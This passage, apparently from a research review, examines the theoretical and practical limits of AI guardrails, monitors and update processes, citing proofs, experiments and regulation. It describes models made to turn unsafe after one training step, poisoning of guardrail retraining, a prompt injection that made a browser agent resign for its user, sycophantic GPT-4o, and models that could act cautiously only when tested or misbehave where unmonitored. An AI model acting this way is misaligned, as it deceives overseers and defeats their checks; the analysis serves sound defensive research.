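2. There are finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, *T* is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, and outputs the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof of *T*.
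4. That program consists of a fixed part plus the number *n*, which takes up only about log₂ *n* bits. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
5. If the program ever finished, 10,020 bits would have been enough to output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. So it never finishes, and the checker never accepts a proof of *T*, even for the prompts where *T* is true.

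The proof does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about how long a program has to be to output a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without knowing that length. For example, a text search perfectly enforces a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", even though the theorem applies to that policy too. The proof even assumes that a program can recognise forbidden prompts, because step 3 goes through them one by one.

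Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, gives a cleaner version with the same gap. For large *n*, no fixed verifier can prove both that an AI system's action complies with a policy and that no program of *n* bits or fewer outputs the action's description. The verifier cannot prove the second claim even by itself, so the result leaves open whether compliance is hard to verify.

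### When an exact guard exists

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) provides a stronger basis for Vassilev's conclusion. It defines an exact guard as one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning some program always finishes with the right answer about whether an output breaks the policy.

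A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, meaning that a program can always tell whether an output breaks it, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is undecidable, for reasons that go back to Alan Turing. Every guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes, and a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. Building the restraint into the model has a similar drawback. If a model never wrote a harmful program, there would also be infinitely many safe programs it could not write.

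Real models have length limits, so the forbidden outputs form a finite set and an exact guard exists in principle as an enormous table. Amer and colleagues add that if the policy is undecidable, no general method can produce the right table for every length limit. Vassilev has a second theorem for models with finite context windows, but one branch of its proof shows only that the checker cannot prove a false statement, which is how a checker should behave.

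### "Solve this puzzle, then open the safe"

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) explains why it is hard to judge programs in advance. In the paper's example, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads the code and decides which ones may run. No program is allowed to open a safe. The gatekeeper approves a program only if it finds a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check.

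Suppose the assistant submits a program that searches for a solution to a puzzle and opens the safe when it finds one. If the puzzle has a solution, the program will eventually find it. Otherwise, the program searches forever and the safe stays shut. A certificate of safety would therefore have to prove that the search never ends. Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can work out, for every computation, whether it will end, so no checkable rulebook can have a certificate for every endless search.

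One such puzzle is to find an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps. It checked every even number up to 2,000,004 and did nothing forbidden, but this doesn't prove that it never will.

Watching a program can still confirm a violation, because nothing the program does after opening the safe can undo the violation. Pérez-Acle also considers two other rules, for which watching can fail to confirm even violations.

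| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program received | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |
| Never open the safe in the first *T* steps | Yes | Yes, but sometimes at a cost of about *T* steps |

A finite record can't show that two reports will always match, or that a report has stopped rather than being slow. It also covers only some of the customers, and those still waiting may yet get an answer.

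Adding rules still leaves some safe programs uncertified. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that it does not certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. A certificate would make the program unsafe, so the rulebook cannot contain one. The search therefore never ends, and the program never opens the safe. Its code is longer than the rulebook's checking code by a roughly fixed amount, about 940 characters in Pérez-Acle's tests.

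A gatekeeper that runs only certified programs would still keep the safe shut, and its only mistakes would be refusing harmless programs. The theorem implies that a sufficiently strict gatekeeper must refuse some harmless programs, but not that attackers can get past it.

### What a time limit changes

Most real systems stop a program after a set time. With a limit of *T* steps, the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox for *T* steps and see whether it tries to open the safe. A faster method would have to judge the program without running it to the end.

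No faster method can always be right. Pérez-Acle's counterexample is a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code, then opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". Any gatekeeper that answers well before the limit is wrong about this program. Checking can take an enormous number of steps even on a small machine, because 40 bits of memory have about a trillion possible states, and a program may pass through most of them before it acts.

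A gatekeeper can still make a useful guarantee if it does not try to judge everything. Let *O* be the programs it is obliged to admit and *P* all the programs that the rule permits. It needs a checkable list *A* such that

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

For example, *O* might contain only programs that load a number and return it, which the gatekeeper can recognise from their form. The Linux operating system uses this approach for small programs called eBPF extensions. Its verifier admits the ones it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

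The gatekeeper can also wait until the program acts. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on named actions if it observes every action and can stop each one. Structural constraints such as permission lists avoid undecidability this way. The guarantee does not cover ordinary actions with harmful content, such as writing a file that contains malware, because the monitor would have to determine whether the content is harmful, which may again be undecidable.

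### Filters weaker than the model

Some mathematical limits apply only to runtime checks. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) study filters that have less computing time than the model they protect. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no such filter can reliably distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The general reason is that understanding a prompt can require more computation than the filter can do.

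A filter that reads the model's output is not a complete solution. Ball and colleagues show that such a filter can fail even with more time than the model if the harm depends on long-term consequences that take too much computation to work out. They conclude that safety cannot depend only on filters outside the model, and that auditors need access to the model's weights.

This is a problem for the usual view that runtime checks make up for the weaknesses of training. Guardrail classifiers are usually much smaller than the models they guard, so the assumption about computing time is realistic. But Ball and colleagues construct the models in their proofs and do not show that every deployed model behaves the same way. They also do not prove that training or probes would succeed where outside filters fail.

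In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove a narrower limit, which applies to defences that rewrite prompts before the model receives them. If such a defence gives similar prompts similar rewrites and leaves safe prompts unchanged, it must also leave unchanged some prompts exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. They state that this does not rule out training-time alignment or classifiers that reject prompts outright.

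### How often the worst case occurs

Pérez-Acle's simulations give some idea of how much the worst case matters for programs that nobody designed to cause trouble. They used 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions for a simple simulated machine, and 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. A gatekeeper that ran each program for 8 steps wrongly approved 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. With 16 steps the share fell to 2.9%, and with 32 steps to 0.2%. At 64 steps the gatekeeper missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and at 128 steps or more it missed none.

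Running the tests of the rule on secrets for longer did not eliminate one error. Some compliant programs publish the same endless report whatever the secret memo contains, but at a speed that depends on the memo, so the two reports have different lengths whenever the test stops. For this reason, the tests wrongly flagged up to 0.37% of compliant programs, even after 4,096 steps.

The results were very different when the programs were hostile. Pérez-Acle gave each of eight gatekeepers a program that obtained that gatekeeper's verdict and did the opposite, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that used all the available time was always right, while the other seven were wrong at every limit. Those seven included crude gatekeepers, such as one that approved everything, but also one that ran the program for half the available time.

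Random instructions are a poor model of the code that people ask an AI to write, and Pérez-Acle makes no estimate for real agents. The hostile programs also contain a copy of the gatekeeper's code, which a real attacker may not have. Still, the contrast between random and hostile programs is a good reason not to treat a low error rate on ordinary traffic as evidence of how well the gatekeeper handles attackers.

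Amer and colleagues make the same distinction for text. Their theorem is about the number of mistakes, and infinitely many mistakes can still be rare in use. If a model's outputs follow a fixed probability distribution, some finite list of texts contains more than 99.9% of what the model will produce. A guard that passes the permitted texts on that list and blocks everything else would let nothing forbidden through, and it would block a permitted text less than 0.1% of the time.

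Nobody could write out that list in practice, but because it exists, the theorem cannot explain a particular error rate, such as the 31% of unsafe replies that Llama Guard 4 missed in Meta's test. Better training data or a better classifier might greatly reduce that figure.

### Whether updating escapes the limits

An update can fix any particular omission in Pérez-Acle's rulebook. Someone who trusts the first rulebook can follow the argument, see that the omitted program is harmless and add it. But the second rulebook is finite too, so the same construction produces another program that it omits. The same is true of axioms in mathematics. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) notes that stronger axioms may settle one statement but will leave others undecided. Vassilev told NIST that adding statements leaves you "back to where you started".

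The theorem still applies to an endless series of updates if a fixed program generates them. Pérez-Acle shows that such a series is equivalent to a single checkable rulebook, because a certificate can record when each rule was added. People who add rules after seeing real failures are not a fixed program, so this argument may not cover them. But at any given moment they have added only finitely many rules, so the theorem applies to the version in use.

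Checking updates has a related limit. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) shows that no algorithm can determine, for every system that rewrites its own code, whether its next change will keep it safe. A second AI could supervise such a system, but if it were equally general, it would need a supervisor for the same reason. A company can still test a particular update before releasing it.

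### Making attacks more expensive

NIST recommends that red teams, testers who attack the system on purpose, search constantly for new adversarial prompts, and that developers update the guardrails against what they find. It also recommends that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev describes the goal as making new exploits too expensive for attackers to find.

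That is an economic argument, which the theorem doesn't address. The theorem holds whether the next jailbreak takes five minutes or five years to find. Vassilev's article gives a more modest reason to update, which is that prompts that worked against the old policy may fail against the new one. Only experiments, such as the comparisons of frozen and retrained detectors, can show whether this happens.

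A simple model shows what the economic argument needs. Suppose finding a jailbreak costs an attacker *c*, using it is worth *v* a day, and the company closes it after *L* days. The attack pays only if

*vL* > *c*.

If a jailbreak costs $5,000 to find (*c*) and earns the attacker $1,000 a day (*v*), the attacker gains $9,000 when the company takes 14 days to block it but loses $4,000 when the company takes one day. Fast updates could therefore discourage attacks even though another jailbreak always exists.

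They would not deter someone who values a single answer at more than $5,000. Attackers can also reuse exploits. Vassilev warns that an exploit found in one company's system usually soon appears in others with the same weakness, which spreads the cost of finding it over several targets. Programs that automatically revise failed attacks could also lower *c*.

Amer and colleagues give a formula for the remaining risk. Let *α* be the probability that a given use comes from an attacker, *σ* the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and *λ* the minimum loss when that happens. The expected loss per use is then at least

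*α* × *σ* × *λ*.

The update in the earlier latency example lowers only *σ*, from 0.8 to 0.05. Deterrence would lower *α*, and quick recovery would lower *λ*. None of these numbers follows from a theorem about finite rulebooks, so a company has to estimate them from its own tests and incidents. It also has to measure *σ* again whenever attackers change technique, because the 0.05 applies only to the attack the update was built to stop.

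## What can go wrong when a safeguard keeps changing

An update that fixes one weakness in a safeguard can introduce another. The new version may miss an attack that the previous version caught, or block harmless requests that used to pass. A frozen safeguard avoids this risk. If a company measured the safeguard's error rates last month, those rates will still hold today unless the traffic, the guarded model or the policy has changed.

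### The case for freezing

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual process as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. Because the developer freezes the model before testing, testers examine the same weights that people will use, and their results stay valid until the next release.

The Initiative contrasts this with continual learning, in which a model's weights change while people use it. In its hypothetical example, a coding assistant called CodeBot passes its safety tests and then learns from users for six months. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. It may also learn to recognise questions that look like tests and answer them more cautiously. The original test results no longer apply to the changed model, even though nobody has attacked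 it.

Testing a learning model more often only partly solves this, because a thorough audit can take weeks. If an audit takes three weeks and the model updates every hour, the model will have changed about 500 times before the report arrives. One remedy is to update less often. For example, a company could save up two weeks of changes, freeze the result, audit it and only then release it. Users would get a model several weeks out of date, but auditors would have examined every version in use.

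That delay lets more attacks past a guardrail. In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks a day, each day of delay before an update let through another 750. Adding a three-week audit to a one-day update would raise the number missed in 30 days from 2,250 to 18,000. Guardrail updates therefore need quicker tests than a new large model does.

Continual training can also hide problems in the main model. If developers train away any bad behaviour they notice, a model with bad aims might learn which situations they can monitor and misbehave only in the others. The developers would then lose the evidence that something was wrong. This worry applies much less to a guardrail classifier, which only labels text, so the case for freezing is stronger for the main model than for its guardrail.

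The Initiative acknowledges that the most capable models don't yet use continual learning at scale. Most guardrails don't learn continuously either. Sangfor and Uber release separate versions and can test each one. Kim and colleagues' memory system changes every night, but its policies are written down, so an operator can delete a bad one. By contrast, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

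### Forgetting old threats

A neural network uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it on one can make it worse at another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a guardrail blocks too much harmless role play, and its developer retrains it on harmless examples. The guardrail learns to treat phrases such as "pretend you are" as weaker evidence of harm. An old jailbreak that scored 0.6, partly because of that phrase, might now score 0.4, below the 0.5 threshold for blocking. If the new training data contains nothing like that jailbreak, the retraining won't correct this error.

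In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained guardrails on five areas of harm in sequence, including cyberattacks and violations by agents. Single models of three sizes became worse at identifying the right category of harm after training on the later areas. The researchers' alternative trains a small classifier for each area and then freezes it. A separate model, the router, selects which classifiers examine a conversation. Adding an area leaves the old classifiers unchanged, but the router still needs retraining on a sample from every area, and it could lose its ability to send old threats to the right classifier. When all the training data was available at once, the design hardly helped, with an average F1 across categories of 71.0 against 70.5 for the best single model.

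Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report a much larger loss in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They trained three guard models further on 2,000 ordinary instructions and answers that were meant to be harmless, then gave each model 20 harmful prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85% of the prompts before this training and none afterwards. The refusal rate fell from 35% to 5% for WildGuard, an open-source classifier, but rose from 5% to 15% for Llama Guard 3. In a larger test on WildGuard, the attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%.

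These figures are weak evidence about real updates. The researchers counted refusals by searching for keywords, which is a poor test for models built to output labels. That probably explains why Llama Guard "refused" only 5% of harmful prompts before retraining. The training data also taught the models to follow instructions rather than classify, and few developers would update a guardrail that way. In the retrained Granite Guardian, the measured distance between harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero, which suggests the whole model had broken down, perhaps because the training run failed.

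The usual protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to how well such methods preserve safety than to how well they preserve a model's other skills. Sangfor's results are encouraging, as its guardrail's F1 on requests disguised in classical Chinese was 96.7 just after it learned to recognise them and 96.2 five updates later. Yang and colleagues also conclude that AdaptiveGuard retained what it had learned, but they tested each technique only right after training on it.

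Developers also run regression tests, which check every new version on old cases. Sangfor's release rule includes such a test, but the test compares each new version only with the one in use and allows the score to drop by up to 5 points. Six updates in a row could therefore lower the score on an old threat by 30 points without breaking the rule. The published results show no such decline, and a fixed minimum score for each old threat would prevent it.

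A harder problem is that regression tests cover only known threats. When Sangfor trained its guardrail on role play, an extra stage of reinforcement learning raised F1 on all five threats covered so far, but lowered it from 73.2 to 68.7 on requests disguised as mathematics. The release rule protects performance on old threats, and the guardrail wasn't trained on that disguise until the next update. The new version still scored slightly higher on these requests than the version it replaced, which had scored 66.6.

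### Learning from wrong answers

When a detector labels its own training data, it labels every attack it misses as harmless and is then trained on that mistake. That is why self-training sometimes made Piet and colleagues' detector perform worse than a frozen copy.

Even with correct labels, training a guardrail only on its mistakes can make it overcorrect. Ming and colleagues found that a guardrail facing an unfamiliar threat tends to err in one direction. The first version of Sangfor's guardrail blocked most harmless role play, so the examples it got wrong or classified with low confidence were mostly harmless. When the researchers trained it on only those examples, its false positive rate fell to 3%, but the share of harmful role play it caught also fell, from 97% to 89% or less. (The paper reports 89% for both this share and F1, but its other figures suggest the true share was lower.)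 Adding some examples that the guardrail already handled well, especially harmful ones, prevented that drop.

Honest feedback from users can mislead a safeguard too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a model that learns from user satisfaction. Suppose 1,000 people object to a refusal and 950 of them have a good reason for their request. The model learns that giving in usually pleases people, so it becomes more lenient with all 1,000, including the 50 it was right to refuse.

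Attackers can exploit the same process, because a guardrail that learns from attacks learns from text that attackers wrote. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that tampering with 1% of the retraining data could make a classifier flag up to 100% of certain harmless requests or miss up to 96% of certain harmful ones.

Such damage can be hard to notice in an overall error rate. If a classifier starts to flag every question on a subject that makes up 0.1% of traffic, its false positive rate rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Developers therefore need to report release test results by subject and format as well as in total.

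One defence is to demand more evidence before acting on a report, as Kim and colleagues do with their confidence requirement. Another is to have people check the reports. Ming and colleagues say they kept human confirmation in Sangfor's loop, despite the cost, because it makes the loop hard to poison. But after people confirm a report, automated agents write and check most of the training examples, so an error at that stage could still reach the training set.

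### Staged release and rollback

Companies can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a small share of traffic first. This works better for false alarms than for missed attacks. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, including 1,000 attacks, and tries a new guardrail on 1% of them. If the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the trial blocks about 100 innocent users a day instead of 10, and some of them will complain. If the guardrail has instead become worse at detecting an old kind of attack, so that it misses 20% of all attacks rather than 5%, the trial lets through two attacks a day instead of one every two days. Nobody is likely to notice those among almost 10,000 approved conversations.

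Shadow mode, which Uber uses before its limited rollouts, is better at finding this kind of forgetting. If the new version checks all the traffic without blocking anything, the current version will flag at least 150 attacks a day that the new one lets through. Reviewers can find these attacks by looking at where the two versions disagree, but they won't find attacks that both versions miss.

If a problem appears after release, the company can quickly go back to the previous version, but this reopens the gap that the update was meant to close and cannot undo harm already done. It may not remove the cause either. Sangfor reuses its training examples in every update, so bad examples would return in the next version unless someone removed them.

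### Models that pass every test before an update

A company that plans to retrain a downloaded guardrail might want to know in advance whether it will remain reliable after retraining. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that black-box tests, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs, cannot determine this.

They start with a set *O* of forbidden pairs (*x*, *y*), such as a request for bomb-making instructions and an answer that supplies them. A model *f* with weights *θ* is aligned if *f*(*x*; *θ*) ≠ *y* for every pair in *O*. A single training step on a dataset *V* changes the weights to

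*θ*⁺ = *θ* − *α*∇*L*(*θ*; *V*),

where *L* measures the model's error on *V*, ∇*L* is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and *α* is the size of the step. The model is robust if it remains aligned after this step for every *α* ≥ 0. The theorem holds for any non-empty *O* and *V*, under mild technical conditions. It states that an aligned model need not be robust, and that no black-box test can certify that a model is robust, even with unlimited questions.

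The proof uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. For example, the toy model *f*(*x*) = *w*₂*w*₁*x* returns *x* for every input both when the two weights are 1 and when *w*₁ = 10 and *w*₂ = 0.1, so no black-box test can distinguish the two versions. Suppose each version is then trained for one step on a single example, with input 1 and correct answer 2, using the error ½(*f*(1) − 2)² and a learning rate of *α* = 0.1. The step changes each weight in proportion to the other.

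| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ after the step | 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1 | 10 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 10.01 |
| *w*₂ after the step | 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1 | 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.1 |
| Output for input 1 | 1.21 | 11.01 |

In a neural network, the two weights become matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂. For any invertible matrix *A*, replacing them with *AW*₁ and *W*₂*A*⁻¹ leaves the product and every output unchanged. Bakman and colleagues show how to choose *A* so that one step on *V* makes the model give a particular forbidden answer. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers a model can hide this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

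Researchers tested the idea by training versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B to behave well at first but badly after one training step on 32 harmless instructions. The table gives the share of safe replies to AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The last three columns show the results when the training step used other data.

| Model | Before the step | Same 32 instructions | Similar instructions | Another instruction set | School mathematics |
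|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama, made fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral, original | 85.2% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral, made fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Before the step, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the original. The fragile models also answered trivia questions honestly before the step and mostly wrongly after it. But with a step a tenth as large, the researchers could not produce a model that passed the tests before the step and failed them after it.

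The original models changed little, so the experiment gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such extreme fragility. Bakman and colleagues leave that question open. The proof requires a fragile model's outputs to match a safe model's exactly, but their fragile models did not meet that requirement, so a sufficiently broad test might have exposed them.

The definitions cover any model that turns inputs into outputs, including a guardrail classifier. For a classifier, a forbidden pair would be a harmful prompt and the label "safe". The theorem should therefore apply to classifiers built from the same kind of network, but the experiments used only chat models. The closest evidence on guardrails comes from Hossain and colleagues, whose retraining took nearly 190 steps rather than one and whose measurements are doubtful.

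The theorem concerns tests made before an update, so a company can still apply the update, freeze the result and test that version before anyone relies on it, as Sangfor and Uber do. The theorem is a more serious problem for a safeguard whose weights change while it is in use. It also means that a customer who retrains a guardrail cannot rely on the supplier's test results for the retrained version.

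### How regulators approve planned changes

Regulators of medical devices already have a way to approve software that will change. Under its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan along with a new device. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, once the FDA has authorised the device, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one.

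For example, a company might sell software that finds tumours in lung scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners, specify the test images and set a minimum detection rate. It could address the risk that the retrained software does worse on old scanners. Teaching the software to find broken ribs would fall outside that plan.

The FDA first issued this non-binding guidance in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025. It covers AI-enabled devices in general, and the agency is still working out its approach to generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked how it should evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

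Chatbot guardrails are not normally medical devices, but a similar plan could work for them. Without knowing next year's jailbreaks, a developer can still specify in advance how it will confirm a failure, which tests a new version must pass and when it will roll back an update. Sangfor's release rule already resembles the validation part of such a plan. Even an approved plan could let a faulty update through if its tests were weak or didn't cover old threats.

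The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI used in hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

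Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take measures against any loops that remain. A detector that retrains on its own labels has this problem, although many chatbot guardrails probably fall outside the high-risk category. These two articles explicitly provide for systems that learn after release, although the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists the Act among frameworks that assume a clear line between development and deployment.

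## What the distinction between training time and runtime still explains

Whether a safeguard is inside a model's weights is a separate question from whether anyone updates it, and all four combinations of answers exist.

| | Frozen after release | Updated after release |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the weights | A downloaded copy of Llama 2 7B Chat | The agent in OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas |
| Outside the weights | A downloaded copy of Llama Guard 4 | The rules in AgentTrust, which checks agents' commands |

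A downloaded copy of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, still has the restraint that preference training gave it. A downloaded copy of Llama Guard 4 is just as fixed, although it runs outside the model it checks.

AgentTrust compares each command an agent proposes with 174 text patterns. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports that when a new test case exposed a missing rule, the developers added it.

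OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI repeatedly updates the model itself. OpenAI trained a second model to attack the browser agent. In one attack, this second model planted an email telling the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained the agent against newly found attacks and rolled out the updated model to all Atlas users, along with stronger safeguards around it.

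This loop avoids part of the labelling problem because the attacking model runs its attempts in a simulator that shows which ones work. The loop can't reveal attacks that the attacking model never tries.

### A model that keeps training while it works

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, propose retraining a model throughout its use. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs covers a hypothetical agent that does research for an AI company in an offline data centre. The company sends in questions, lets the agent work for perhaps 12 hours, takes out a paper and resets the data centre. The safeguard works as follows:

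1. Before deployment, two AI systems debate the answers to questions. One breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A model that imitates human judges settles the debate, and training rewards the systems accordingly. The rules aim to make honesty the best strategy.
2. During deployment, the systems also debate each of the agent's actions, for example whether it is the right next step.
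3. After every *k* steps, the developer retrains the agent with the same rewards, so that its error rate does not drift upwards as its work changes.

Retraining corrects an error only after the agent has made it. The proposal therefore requires a low-stakes setting, in which *ρk* is small compared with the total value at stake. Here *ρ* is the most damage a single decision can do, and *k* is the number of decisions between retrainings. If *ρ* is $100 and *k* is 500, the agent can do at most $50,000 of damage before the next correction. If one decision could cause a catastrophe, even retraining after every decision would come too late.

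Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that two of their four main claims fail where a few errors can do great harm. One, that the setting tolerates occasional errors, is then false by definition. The other, that the error rate will stay low, fails because the developer can no longer rely on retraining to correct drift. The developer would need assurance in advance that the model was not behaving well in training while planning to act differently later. Even in low-stakes settings, they do not think current techniques can support a strong version of the argument. They also note that continued training might make the agent capable enough to do serious harm in fewer steps.

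One remedy they suggest is to apply the debate to several candidate actions before the agent carries one out. That would turn a training method into something close to a permission gate.

### What a runtime check can see

Some rules depend on what an agent has already done. A company might allow its agent to read customer records and to email outsiders, but forbid it from emailing outsiders after reading the records. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines a policy for such cases as a function that takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability of a violation.

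They argue that a path-dependent policy requires evaluation at runtime, which is the best argument for the old distinction between training time and runtime. Training can make an agent more likely to follow the rule, but the path does not exist until the agent takes it. Like a runtime check, the agent can usually see this path, but it may not know that managers froze all database changes this morning. A runtime check connected to the company's systems can detect the freeze using a rule that stays the same for years.

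A check must be able to interpret its input as well as receive it. "Forward the invoice to this address" is an ordinary request from a user but a dangerous one from a web page. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) points out that the danger depends on who wrote the instruction and with what authority, while a classifier trained on labelled text can learn only from the wording. In research the paper discusses, adding a single token associated with attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%. A check has a better chance of interpreting text correctly if it also receives a record of where each piece came from.

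Guardrails can also miss harmful text they have received when the input is long. *LongGuard* (2026) compares 15 guardrails on long inputs. WildGuard and ShieldGemma failed almost completely, and several others did worse when the harmful passage was in the middle. The model gpt-oss-safeguard was among the few that still performed well.

### Whether two checks miss the same things

A runtime check can catch what the guarded model misses, but only if the two fail on different cases. Dung and Mai (2025) show why this matters in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail on the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that seven alignment techniques, mostly training methods, share many weaknesses.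 They left monitoring out of the analysis but consider it promising because it works so differently from these techniques.

Yang tested runtime checks on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which deserved blocking. The checks were AgentTrust's rules and four language models acting as judges. In the table, an action counts as caught if the check blocked it or referred it to a person.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
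|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| AgentTrust's rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*,

where *P* is the share of cases that both checks miss and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. Two independent checks give *n* = 2. The two judges in the table give 1.32, and the rules with Opus give 2.06. Across all pairs, *n* was between 1.21 and 1.57 for two judges and between 1.80 and 2.13 for the rules with a judge. A different supplier hardly helped, as a judge from DeepSeek scored between 1.31 and 1.43 when paired with judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

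The judges might miss the same actions because different companies' models learn from much of the same public text. Difficulty alone can also make unrelated judges fail together, because some actions are harder to judge than others. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the extra joint misses to difficulty, depending on the method, and leaves the cause of the rest open. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) could not show that any two of seven jailbreak defences failed independently, and difficulty again explained much of the overlap.

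These studies did not compare a runtime check with the restraint trained into the model it guards. Still, a guardrail built from a language model is likely to resemble the guarded model more than a list of text patterns does. A check is therefore not independent of the model just because it sits outside the weights, though working in a different way may help.

The result for the rules also has limits. Yang's tests included no attacker who adapted to the checks, and they did not establish that the rules and judges were fully independent. On another team's collection of risky commands, the rules and judges were only about midway between independence and complete overlap. The rules did not cover cloud computing, and there they missed 52.9% of the actions that should have been blocked.

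Adding rules for cloud computing did not help the combined system, because any three of the judges together already caught every action that the new rules caught. The new rules did cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a person as misses, so a team that measured each safeguard separately would have recorded an improvement.

### What is cheaper to change, and who can change it

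Training-time safeguards can be expensive to adjust when an organisation's priorities change. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) notes that an agent aligned in training needs retraining each time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o within a year, so this model's trained-in behaviour was not fixed either. An update completed on Friday, 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users and reinforce their anger and doubts. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem, and that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. This reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous weights, which took about 24 hours.

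OpenAI changed the text faster than the weights, but changing the weights still took only a day. It could move that fast because it already had an older version to restore, whereas a new fix would have required training and testing. The speed advantage also applies to text and rules rather than to runtime checks in general, because a guardrail classifier has weights too.

The organisation that bears the risk can also set its own runtime checks. A hospital that rents a model can't retrain it, but it can decide which commands may run on its servers. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes AgentBound, in which an agent's owner writes and cryptographically signs the policies. Each version is immutable, so any change requires a new one. Fixed versions are useful here because an auditor can establish which rules applied to an action.

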